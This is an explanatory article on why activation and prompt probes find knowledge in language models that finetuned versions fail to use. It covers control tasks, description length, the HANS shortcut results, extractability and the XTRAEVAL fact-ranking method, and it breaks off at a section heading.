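# Knowledge that language models hold but do not use: why probes succeed where finetuned models fail

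## Probes, finetuning and what each one measures

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text, and in doing so absorbs a large amount of information about the world. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, meaning information the model can supply from its weights without finding it in the input. Different tests of whether a model knows a fact can give different results. For example, a model may complete a sentence correctly and then, after further training on a task that requires the same fact, get the task wrong.

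*Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models* (Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues, 2023) uses the example that Barack Obama graduated from Harvard. In a hypothetical series of tests on this fact, a researcher first gives a model the words "Barack Obama graduated from", and the model continues with "Harvard". The researcher then trains a small classifier to name the university from the numbers the unchanged model computes while processing Obama's name, and the classifier also picks Harvard. Finally, the researcher finetunes the model itself, training it on other facts to pick the true sentence from a list. When tested on Obama, the finetuned model picks "Barack Obama earned a degree from Stanford" instead of the sentence with Harvard. Kazemnejad and colleagues found failures on known facts in every model they finetuned.

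### Weights, hidden states and two ways of training

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training stops they stay put, and what the model does with a new text follows from them. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of other tokens. The vectors that leave a layer are its hidden states. After the last layer, an output layer turns the hidden state *h* at the position of interest into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

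p(token) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* and *b* are weights too. When the model completes the sentence with "Harvard", that token simply had the highest logit.

Much of the early evidence comes from the model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). Its smaller version has 110 million weights, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. To set the weights, they pretrained the model on some 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens, blanked most of these and trained the model to predict the original 15%. Today's chatbots descend from models that predict the next token from the ones before it, but they also have layers, hidden states and logits.

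Finetuning continues the training on labelled examples of some task. For a classification task, Devlin and colleagues add an output layer with one output per label, then let training change every weight in the model. A two-way classifier on the smaller BERT adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million. The new layer takes as input a single hidden state, at a marker that opens the input text. They note that this hidden state is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before finetuning. Full finetuning must therefore bring the relevant information to that position and train the new layer to use it.

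One can also freeze the model, leaving all its pretrained weights unchanged, and train only new layers on its hidden states. Devlin and colleagues also tried this, and their best frozen set-up scored within 0.3 points of full finetuning on F1, which penalises both missed and false detections. Both methods end in a trained layer that outputs a label, but they test different things. A layer on a frozen model can use only the information that pretraining put into the hidden states. Full finetuning can make hard-to-reach information easier to use, but it can also overwrite information the model already had.

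### Two procedures called probing

The word "probing" covers two procedures. In a prompt probe, a researcher gives the model a piece of text and reads its completion. This changes no weights and, in its plain form, involves no training. An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on the model's hidden states, using labelled examples, to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech or the university a person attended. The model's own weights stay fixed here too.

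Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers because they take a reading at each layer without disturbing the model. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The set-up has barely changed since. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, the weights of all five language models stay frozen and only the probe is trained. Activation probes are the most common way to study what language models know about language. Of the 274 such studies that Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed in *Holmes*, 74% trained classifiers and 20% had the model fill in a blank.

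For facts about the world, the standard set of prompts is LAMA (for Language Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues released with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They count a model as knowing a fact such as (Dante, born in, Florence) if it fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___" with the right word. The facts come from four sources:

- births and deaths from Wikipedia
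- 41 relations from the database Wikidata
- common-sense relations from a collection called ConceptNet
- 305 questions from the reading test SQuAD, which they rewrote as sentences with a blank.

Every answer is a single token, which the model ranks against about 21,000 candidates. On the Wikidata part, which holds 34,039 facts, the larger BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time and in its top ten about 60% of the time. It ranked the right word first far more often for one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5%) than for relations with several right answers, such as "shares border with" (24.3%).

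Petroni and colleagues treat such a score as a lower bound, because another wording might have elicited a fact that their handwritten template missed. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) supports this. It used many prompts for each fact and found that models hold more facts than the best single template reveals. But a prompt probe can also overestimate what a model knows. A baseline that ignores the subject and ranks answers by how common they are for the relation scores 22.0% on the same Wikidata facts, so some of BERT's 32.3% may come from guessing common answers.

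The risk grows when researchers train the prompt. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* kept BERT frozen but replaced the words of the template with free vectors, which they tuned on other facts of the same relation. With the smaller BERT, accuracy on LAMA's Wikidata facts rose from 31.1% to 48.6%. They then tuned prompts in the same way for a network with random weights, which contains no facts, and still recovered some "facts", mostly by eliciting the relation's most common answer. A simple word-counting classifier, without a language model, reached 24.6%. It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed every fact that either control could predict. On the remaining 23,493, tuning the prompt raised accuracy from 24.3% to 33.0%. This is good evidence that BERT held facts the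 handwritten templates had missed, but the gain is only about half as large as on the full set.

### Why a trained probe needs controls

An activation probe always trains on labelled examples, so its accuracy may come from information in the hidden states, or the classifier may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check using ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, and part-of-speech tagging, in which each word of a sentence gets one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so every "dog" in the corpus might be tagged as an adverb. English grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the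 control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. Results on the random tags show that the probe with 1,000 units can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence, though even a linear probe memorises a good deal. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

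Control tasks are still the usual remedy, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as such. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they hardly resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has one fixed tag in the control, and the best possible model for such a task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the check fails. A probe that works through a prompt scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had pointed the opposite way. Control tasks assume that hidden states cannot contain the random tags, but hidden states do carry the word's identity, which determines its tag in a control task.

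A simpler control shuffles the labels across all examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) applies it to 13 recent models, with probes that sort retrieved evidence into three states. The probes score between 0.69 and 0.91 on the real labels and about 0.33, which is chance, on the shuffled ones. This is evidence against leaks in the set-up, but it is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so even a probe that could memorise a great many examples would score at chance on new ones.

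Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort the accuracy costs. Suppose that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, that Bob has only the hidden states, and that Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on it, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on to the end. With *n* labels of *K* kinds, blocks that end at *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₛ = *n*, and a probe *pᵢ* that has seen the first *tᵢ* examples, the total length is

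L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | their hidden states)

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. If the probe catches on after a few examples, the later blocks cost almost nothing and the code is short. If it has to memorise, every block stays expensive.

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment using description length. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random tags 515. At the level below, where each word has a fixed vector that ignores its context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took more kilobits to send (302 against 173). When Voita and Titov varied the size and depth of the probe at that level, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten settings and description length in none. Description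 length measures extractability, meaning how easily a probe learns to read a feature, which also matters when two features compete during finetuning.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which probes did at least as well on random representations as on trained ones. The paper's own measure, which is closely related to description length, did not rank the random representation above the trained one in any of 28 tasks.

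Negative probe results need to be interpreted as carefully as positive ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that a negative result shows only that a linear classifier could not read the property at the chosen point in the model, and that the property may still be present in another form or at another layer. None of these controls can establish that the model itself uses the information the probe reads.

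### The gap and six explanations for it

To turn the disagreement over Obama into a measurement, one runs both tests on the same set of facts *S* and subtracts:

gap(*S*) = accuracy of the probe on *S* − accuracy of the finetuned model on *S*

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of *S*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt probe gets 400 facts out of 1,000 right, and that the finetuned model gets 320 of those 400 right. On the 400 facts the gap is 100% − 80% = 20 points, so the model fails to apply one known fact in five. But if the finetuned model also correctly guesses 80 facts that the probe missed, both score 40% on the full 1,000, which hides the gap. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore build their finetuning task only from facts that the model has already completed correctly. The utilization gap is the share of those facts that the finetuned model then gets wrong.

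The format of each test also affects its scores, because a random choice between two sentences is right half the time, while a random choice among 21,000 words is almost never right. A finetuned model that picks from a short list therefore gets more answers right by chance, so the measured gap between it and the probe is, if anything, too small.

Six explanations are in play, and several can hold at once:

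1. The probe gives too much credit, because it guesses or learns the task from its own training data, and the model never had the fact in any usable form.
2. The finetuning data favour an easier feature, so the model learns a shortcut, such as word overlap between two sentences, that predicts the training labels without being what the task is about.
3. The weights store the fact in a form that the task cannot reach, a possibility behind the distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) between facts that a model can reproduce in some context and facts that it recalls however one phrases the question.
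4. Finetuning damages or suppresses the fact; *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* reports, for example, that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes its recall of facts worse.
5. The answer is present in the hidden states but does not get to the layers that need it, or they do not use it: in one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right value in 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one.
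6. The answer gets as far as the logits and is lost at the output, as with a small model in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) that answered "yes" to every logic question and so scored 50%, although the margin between its logits for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance.

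## Finetuned classifiers that ignore grammatical features they encode

The idea that finetuning data can favour an easier feature came out of research on grammar. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers who trained activation probes on BERT and similar models kept finding detailed information about sentence structure. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites a probing study that recovered semantic roles (who did what to whom) from BERT with more than 90% accuracy. Over the same years, other researchers wrote challenge sets, which are test sets that a model needs a particular feature to answer correctly. Classifiers finetuned from BERT failed many of them. One labelled "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge".

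### The HANS test of textual inference

That error comes from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set, MNLI, holds 392,702 labelled pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI pick up three rules of thumb. Each rule outputs "entailment" under a simple condition, and each has clear exceptions:

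- **Lexical overlap:** all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in any order. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete unit in the premise's parse tree, such as a clause. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

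To test for these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The rule being tested gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They chose nouns that are plausible as both subjects and objects of the verbs, so plausibility does not help a model find the answer. They then finetuned BERT on MNLI and compared it with three older networks that they trained on MNLI alone. Each cell in the table gives accuracy (%) where the rule is right, then where it is wrong. Chance is 50%.

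| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |
| ESIM (takes words in order) | 77 | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 |
| SPINN (takes a parse tree) | 67 | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 |
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 |

BERT got few of the exceptions right, scoring 39% on those with a conjunction ("the actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "the actor saw the doctor") and 0% on those that swap subject and object. Crowd workers, by contrast, did about as well on the exceptions (77%) as on the pairs where the rules work (75%), and scored 76% overall on a sample of HANS. Three linguists averaged 97%.

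McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object, and they thought it unlikely that finetuning on a much smaller corpus had changed this ability much. They mostly blame MNLI, which contains 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can handle those pairs with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

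If the training data cause the failure, different data should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI and finetuned again. BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% in all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score did not drop (84.4%, against 84.1% before).

To check whether BERT had memorised the templates, a further test used templates withheld from training. Accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped rose from 0% to 100% even when training included no such swaps. But when the only passive pairs in training were ones without entailment, BERT scored 0% on passive pairs with entailment, and the reverse also gave 0%. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to give every pair with a passive premise the same label. Another test used comparatives, a construction that HANS lacks, from a dataset with different words. Accuracy on the exceptions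 rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Encoding a feature long before preferring it

The evidence that BERT had the relevant grammar comes from other researchers' tests of other tasks. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same models can pick up a grammatical feature and whether they rely on it when an easier feature would do. They pretrained 12 models with the design of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words.

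Warstadt and colleagues' test set, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has its main verb in the "-ing" form and also contains the word "the", while no negative sentence has either. A classifier can therefore fit the training data perfectly using either the verb form or the word "the". Each test sentence has only one of the two features, and the test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences. Warstadt and colleagues score the finetuned model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical feature, where +1 means it always follows the grammatical feature and −1 means it always follows the surface feature. They also finetuned every model on control tasks where only one feature varies.

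Most models scored almost perfectly on the control tasks, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did not learn two grammatical features well (whether a sentence contains an adjective, and a distinction between "eager to sleep" and "likely to sleep"). On the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base, pretrained on 30 billion words, consistently leaned towards the grammatical feature, and even it often followed the surface feature. So a million words of pretraining were enough for a model to learn some grammatical features when no other feature solved the task, but the preference for them appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

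Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences in each task with sentences that fit only the grammatical feature. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences to switch to that feature. Those pretrained on 1 billion words switched once the training set held between 10 and 30, those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100, and those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched.

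Two details of the set-up limit this conclusion. The control tasks involve finetuning the whole model, so good results on them show that the model can easily learn a feature, but not that a probe could read it from the frozen model. Warstadt and colleagues also considered smaller networks for the smaller corpora, so their models may differ in more than the amount of training text.

The results also varied widely between pairs of features. Most models relied on grammar rather than sentence length, even without any examples that separated the two, but they strongly favoured capitalisation (whether a sentence is in title case) over grammar. A theory of shortcuts therefore has to explain why models rely on some surface features and not others.

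### Extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues propose that two quantities together predict which feature a finetuned model will use. They assume a target feature *t*, which always determines the label, and a shortcut feature *s*, which often occurs together with *t*. An example can have both features, neither, only the shortcut or only the target. Their training sets contain examples with both (label 1), examples with neither (label 0) and a varying number with only the shortcut (label 0). Evidence against the shortcut is the share of such examples in the training set *D*:

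evidence = (number of shortcut-only examples in *D*) / (number of examples in *D*)

They measure extractability by description length, where a shorter code means an easier feature, and compare the two features by a ratio:

relative extractability = MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*)

MDL stands for minimum description length. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to learn than the shortcut. The hypothesis is that the higher this ratio is, the less evidence a model needs before it relies on the target.

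In their simplest experiment, a small network with no pretraining receives sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut is always that the sequence contains a 2. If the target is that the first number equals the last, and the training set has 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, then either feature predicts every label. If 0.1% of the set, or 200 sequences, is replaced with ones that contain a 2 but start and end differently, the shortcut gets those 200 wrong and is 99.9% accurate. With 10% replaced, it gets 20,000 wrong and is 90% accurate, and with 50% replaced, it is 50% accurate. The target stays 100% accurate throughout, so a learner that only maximized accuracy would use it as soon as the set included any of these replacements.

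The network's behaviour depended on how hard the target was to extract:

| Target feature | Description length of target (kilobits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| First number equals last | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

When the target was "contains a 1", 0.1% evidence was enough to eliminate errors on shortcut-only sequences. When it was "first equals last", the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large part of the training set contradicted that shortcut. The description lengths give an order of difficulty, not a precise scale. For two of the features, they exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send the 200,000 yes-or-no labels uncompressed, because the classifiers overfitted the small first blocks of data.

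A likely mechanism is that an easy feature removes most of the error early in training, leaving little to push the network towards the harder feature. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes this pattern in language models, where the loss drops as soon as a model captures one easy feature, even though deeper features remain unlearned. Its remedy is to train a small model briefly, use how its losses change to find examples that lack an easy feature, and repeat those examples in the main model's training data. The main model then learns easy and difficult features at a more even pace and reaches a lower loss on held-out data.

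Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets in which a model has to tell grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. In one, the target feature is whether "ever" appears in a context that allows it, and the shortcut is whether the sentence contains a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features, while the ungrammatical "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the negation. They finetuned each model on 2,000 sentences at evidence levels from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest level at which it solved the task almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99).

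The more extractable the target feature was relative to the shortcut, the less evidence the models needed to rely on it. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract, models relied on it even if no training example separated it from the shortcut. BERT and T5 also learned every target feature with more than 99% accuracy when trained on it alone, so they could detect the features they failed to use when evidence was scarce.

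These correlations rest on 20 datasets, each with one target and one shortcut, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not established a causal link. They measured description length by training classifiers with all weights free to change, which is close to measuring how quickly finetuning learns each feature by itself. It is therefore less surprising that description length predicts what finetuning learns when both features are present. The correlations are weaker evidence that a probe on a frozen model would predict the same thing.

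The account fits HANS fairly well. The 261 exceptions to the overlap rule make up 0.07% of MNLI, below the lowest nonzero proportion that Lovering and colleagues tested. McCoy and colleagues raised the proportion to about 3.6% by adding 30,000 pairs, half of them exceptions, and BERT stopped following the rule on HANS. But MNLI differs from the toy case. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) found complete word overlap in only 1.6% of MNLI's entailment pairs. BERT could not have reached 84% on MNLI with the strict overlap rule alone, so it must have learned other features too, perhaps including a looser rule that more overlap makes entailment more likely.

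### The same account under reinforcement learning

Developers of chatbots usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, a person or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether extractability and evidence also matter in this kind of training. They gave GPT-2 prompts from film reviews and rewarded it for writing a positive continuation when the prompt had the target feature and a negative one when it did not. In one task, each prompt opened with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating.

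When no training prompt separated the target feature from the shortcut, GPT-2 earned more reward on test prompts that did separate them if the target was easier to extract. As expected, training on prompts that contained only the shortcut helped GPT-2 on test prompts of the same kind. For the task with the easiest target, GPT-2 earned high reward on those test prompts without any shortcut-only prompts in training. For three harder tasks, shortcut-only prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

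In the rating task, more evidence improved results on prompts with only the target. In most of the other tasks, GPT-2 learned that the shortcut alone calls for negative text, but not that the target alone calls for positive text. In the hardest task, where the target depends on counting spaces, strong evidence also sharply reduced the reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. They also excluded training runs that ended with low reward on prompts with neither feature. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that evidence steers a model away from a shortcut more strongly than the claim that the model then adopts the target.

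### Debiased models in which the bias is easier to read

Debiasing methods try to weaken a shortcut during finetuning without new data. Many of them use a second, deliberately weak model that learns little besides the shortcut. One method, debiased focal loss, then gives each training example a weight that depends on the weak model:

loss = −(1 − *p*_weak)^γ log *p*_main

Here *p*_weak and *p*_main are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the debiasing. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.64 if it gives a probability of 0.2. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut does not solve.

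In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that debiasing made the shortcut easier to read from the model's hidden states in most of their comparisons. They finetuned BERT on MNLI with and without debiasing, froze the models and trained linear probes on the hidden state from which the classifier computes its label. One probe predicts whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and another whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. They report compression, the length of the uncompressed labels divided by their description length, so a higher number means the feature is easier to read. The debiased row below is for focal loss with a very small BERT as the weak model, trained together with the main one.

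| Version of BERT | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS exceptions (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS exceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Finetuned | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Finetuned and debiased | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

All eight debiased models trained on MNLI did better on the HANS exceptions than ordinary finetuning, and probes extracted the shortcut more easily from all eight. Raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression. But on SNLI, a similar dataset, two debiased models improved on HANS although their compression was lower than the baseline's. For negation words on MNLI, the correlation between compression and robustness was negative (−0.26). Each correlation covers only six to eight models. HANS scores also vary widely between runs. Ordinary finetuning averaged 38.9% on the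 overlap exceptions over five runs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so the 16% that McCoy and colleagues reported for BERT should not be read as a fixed property of the model.

This does not contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability to predict what finetuning would do, while Mendelson and Belinkov measured it in the finetuned model. The shortcut became easier to read while most of the models relied on it less, possibly because a model has to detect overlapping pairs to treat them differently from other pairs. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to remove the feature and see whether the model's answers change.

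Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine general properties of sentences, which bears on McCoy and colleagues' assumption that finetuning left BERT's grammar largely intact. Finetuning on MNLI made almost all of these properties harder to extract. For a test of whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, compression fell from 2.41 to 1.61, compared with 1.39 for random weights. The hidden state that feeds the classifier had therefore lost much of this information, though the hidden states of other tokens may have kept it. This loss cannot fully explain the failures on HANS, because the debiased models did much better there even though their average compression was only 1.67.

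### Tests on larger models

Finetuned models more than 60 times the size of BERT still show the pattern. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92% or more on MNLI and above 99% on the HANS pairs with entailment. On the pairs without entailment, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%, both below chance. Adding a written hint about the right approach to the training prompts changed these scores little (42.3% and 43.4%). A method that also trains the model away from the answers it gives under a misleading hint reached 47.5% and 50.3%.

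Supplying the sentence structure explicitly does not solve the problem either. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that finetuned baselines labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment, although only half of them are. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the text made the models label about 87% of the pairs as non-entailment.

Gao and colleagues also built an arithmetic task in which two rules fit the training data equally well. Each of the 200 training examples gives two numbers and an answer that is both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2, such as 17 and 21 with the answer 19. For a test pair such as 17 and 5, the two rules give 19 and 3. After ordinary finetuning, Llama followed the first rule in 65.3% of the test cases and the second in 34.7%. Adding or subtracting 2 is easy for a model of this size, so the errors under either rule come from the choice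 of rule rather than an inability to do the arithmetic.

A third task comes closer to factual knowledge. Llama learned to choose among five diagnoses from a description of a patient. Some of the training descriptions included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. The finetuned model scored 65.8% on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% when a misleading suggestion was added to the same clinical evidence. So in at least 28.8% of the cases, it reached the right diagnosis from the evidence alone but gave a wrong one when the misleading suggestion was added.

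Finetuning data also affects how much models of this size rely on word overlap. Zhang and Pavlick took Llama-2-7B classifiers and finetuned them further on artificial data in which every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no non-entailment pair did. As this training went on, accuracy on overlapping HANS pairs without entailment fell towards zero. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), whose tests include GPT-5.1, finds that single shortcuts of this kind affect newer models less than older ones, but accuracy still falls quickly when each example contains several shortcuts that all point to the same answer.

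The behaviour that Lovering and colleagues set out to explain has therefore persisted in larger models, but their explanation has been tested less. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhang and Pavlick measured how extractable the competing features were, so the direct evidence that extractability matters still comes from models the size of BERT, T5 and GPT-2.

### When the shortcut also works in training

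In all of these experiments, a model could do well on the training data without the target feature. In the ambiguous MSGS tasks, using the grammatical feature does not improve performance on the training data, and in MNLI the exceptions to the overlap rule are too rare to affect it much. If a model follows the shortcut and fails on the test set, its failure therefore does not show that it is unable to apply what it encodes.

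When researchers removed the shortcut, the models usually learned the feature. Most RoBERTa models scored nearly perfectly on the MSGS control tasks, BERT and T5 learned all of Lovering and colleagues' target features in isolation, and BERT scored about 100% on HANS after training on enough exceptions to the shortcut. For grammar, the gap between probe and finetuned model mostly closes when the model cannot fit the training data without the feature. Testing whether the same holds for facts, such as which university Obama attended, requires a finetuning task built from facts the model can already recall, with wrong options that it cannot rule out using an easier feature.

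## Finetuning models on facts they can already recall

Kazemnejad and colleagues built such a task in 2023. Their method, XTRAEVAL (Extract, Train, and Evaluate), finds the facts a model completes correctly. It then turns only those facts into a ranking task, finetunes the model on 60% of them and tests it on the other 40%. Any fact the model gets wrong in the test is therefore one it completed correctly before finetuning.

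They applied the method to versions of BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019), GPT-Neo (2021) and OPT (2022) with about 125 million weights each, and then to larger versions of OPT and to LLaMA (2023), with up to 13 billion weights. All of these models are now outdated, and they had been pretrained but not given the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions or to reason before answering.

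### Extracting the facts with soft prompts

Kazemnejad and colleagues used the 34,039 Wikidata facts in LAMA. Each fact has a head (Barack Obama), a relation (graduated from) and a tail (Harvard). To find out which tails a model can supply, they used soft prompts, following *Learning How to Ask* (Qin and Eisner, 2021). Soft prompts are trained vectors that replace the words of a template, like those Zhong and colleagues tuned for a frozen BERT.

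Qin and Eisner give the example of "performed until his death in", a prompt for dates of death that suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. Training the prompt's vectors can weaken the parts that imply a profession or a gender. With the smaller BERT, soft prompts that started from LAMA's handwritten templates raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 47.7%. Soft prompts that started from random vectors reached 48.1%, so the wording of the original template hardly mattered.

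Kazemnejad and colleagues put three trained vectors before the head and three after it, with a separate set for each relation. For BERT that makes 6 × 768 = 4,608 trained numbers per relation. They trained the vectors on 29,029 facts from outside the test collection. They counted a LAMA fact as known only if the model ranked the right tail first.

### The ranking task

Each known fact has a question that leaves out the tail, such as "Where did Barack Obama graduate from?", and a set of one-sentence documents. One document states the fact. The others use the same kind of template but have one or more parts of the fact replaced at random.

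| Kept from the fact | Example | Number in training | Number in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts (the right answer) | Barack Obama graduated from Harvard | 1 | 1 |
| Head and relation | Barack Obama earned a degree from Stanford | 4 | one for every wrong tail |
| Relation and tail | Bill Gates received his degree from Harvard | 4 | 50 |
| Head and tail | Barack Obama was born in Harvard | 4 | 50 |
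| Tail | Steve Jobs died in Harvard | 0 | 50 |
| Relation | McGill is the alma mater of Justin Trudeau | 0 | 50 |
| Head | Barack Obama is located in London | 0 | 50 |
| Nothing | Michael Jordan was a football player by profession | 0 | 50 |

The test list also includes 50 true sentences about other facts, so a model cannot succeed by picking just any true sentence. The right sentence has to rank above more than 350 others in total, so a random choice would be right less than 0.3% of the time.

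The model reads the question and one sentence together. A new layer, which starts from random weights, turns a single hidden state into a score *s*. In BERT and RoBERTa this is the hidden state at the marker that opens the text, and in GPT-Neo and OPT it is the one at the last token. Finetuning changes all the weights to reduce

loss = −log [ exp(*s*(*q*, *d*⁺)) / Σ exp(*s*(*q*, *d*)) ]

where *q* is the question, *d*⁺ is the right sentence, and the sum runs over the right sentence and the 12 false ones. The loss is small when the right sentence scores far above the rest.

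If a model gives all 13 sentences the same score, the loss is ln 13 = 2.56. It can reject eight false sentences because they name a different person or relation from the question. Guessing among the remaining five lowers the loss to ln 5 = 1.61. To get lower, the model has to tell Harvard from Stanford and three other tails, which requires knowing the fact because the question contains no clue. On MNLI, by contrast, a model could reach high accuracy without the grammar that HANS tests.

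### Known facts that the finetuned models got wrong

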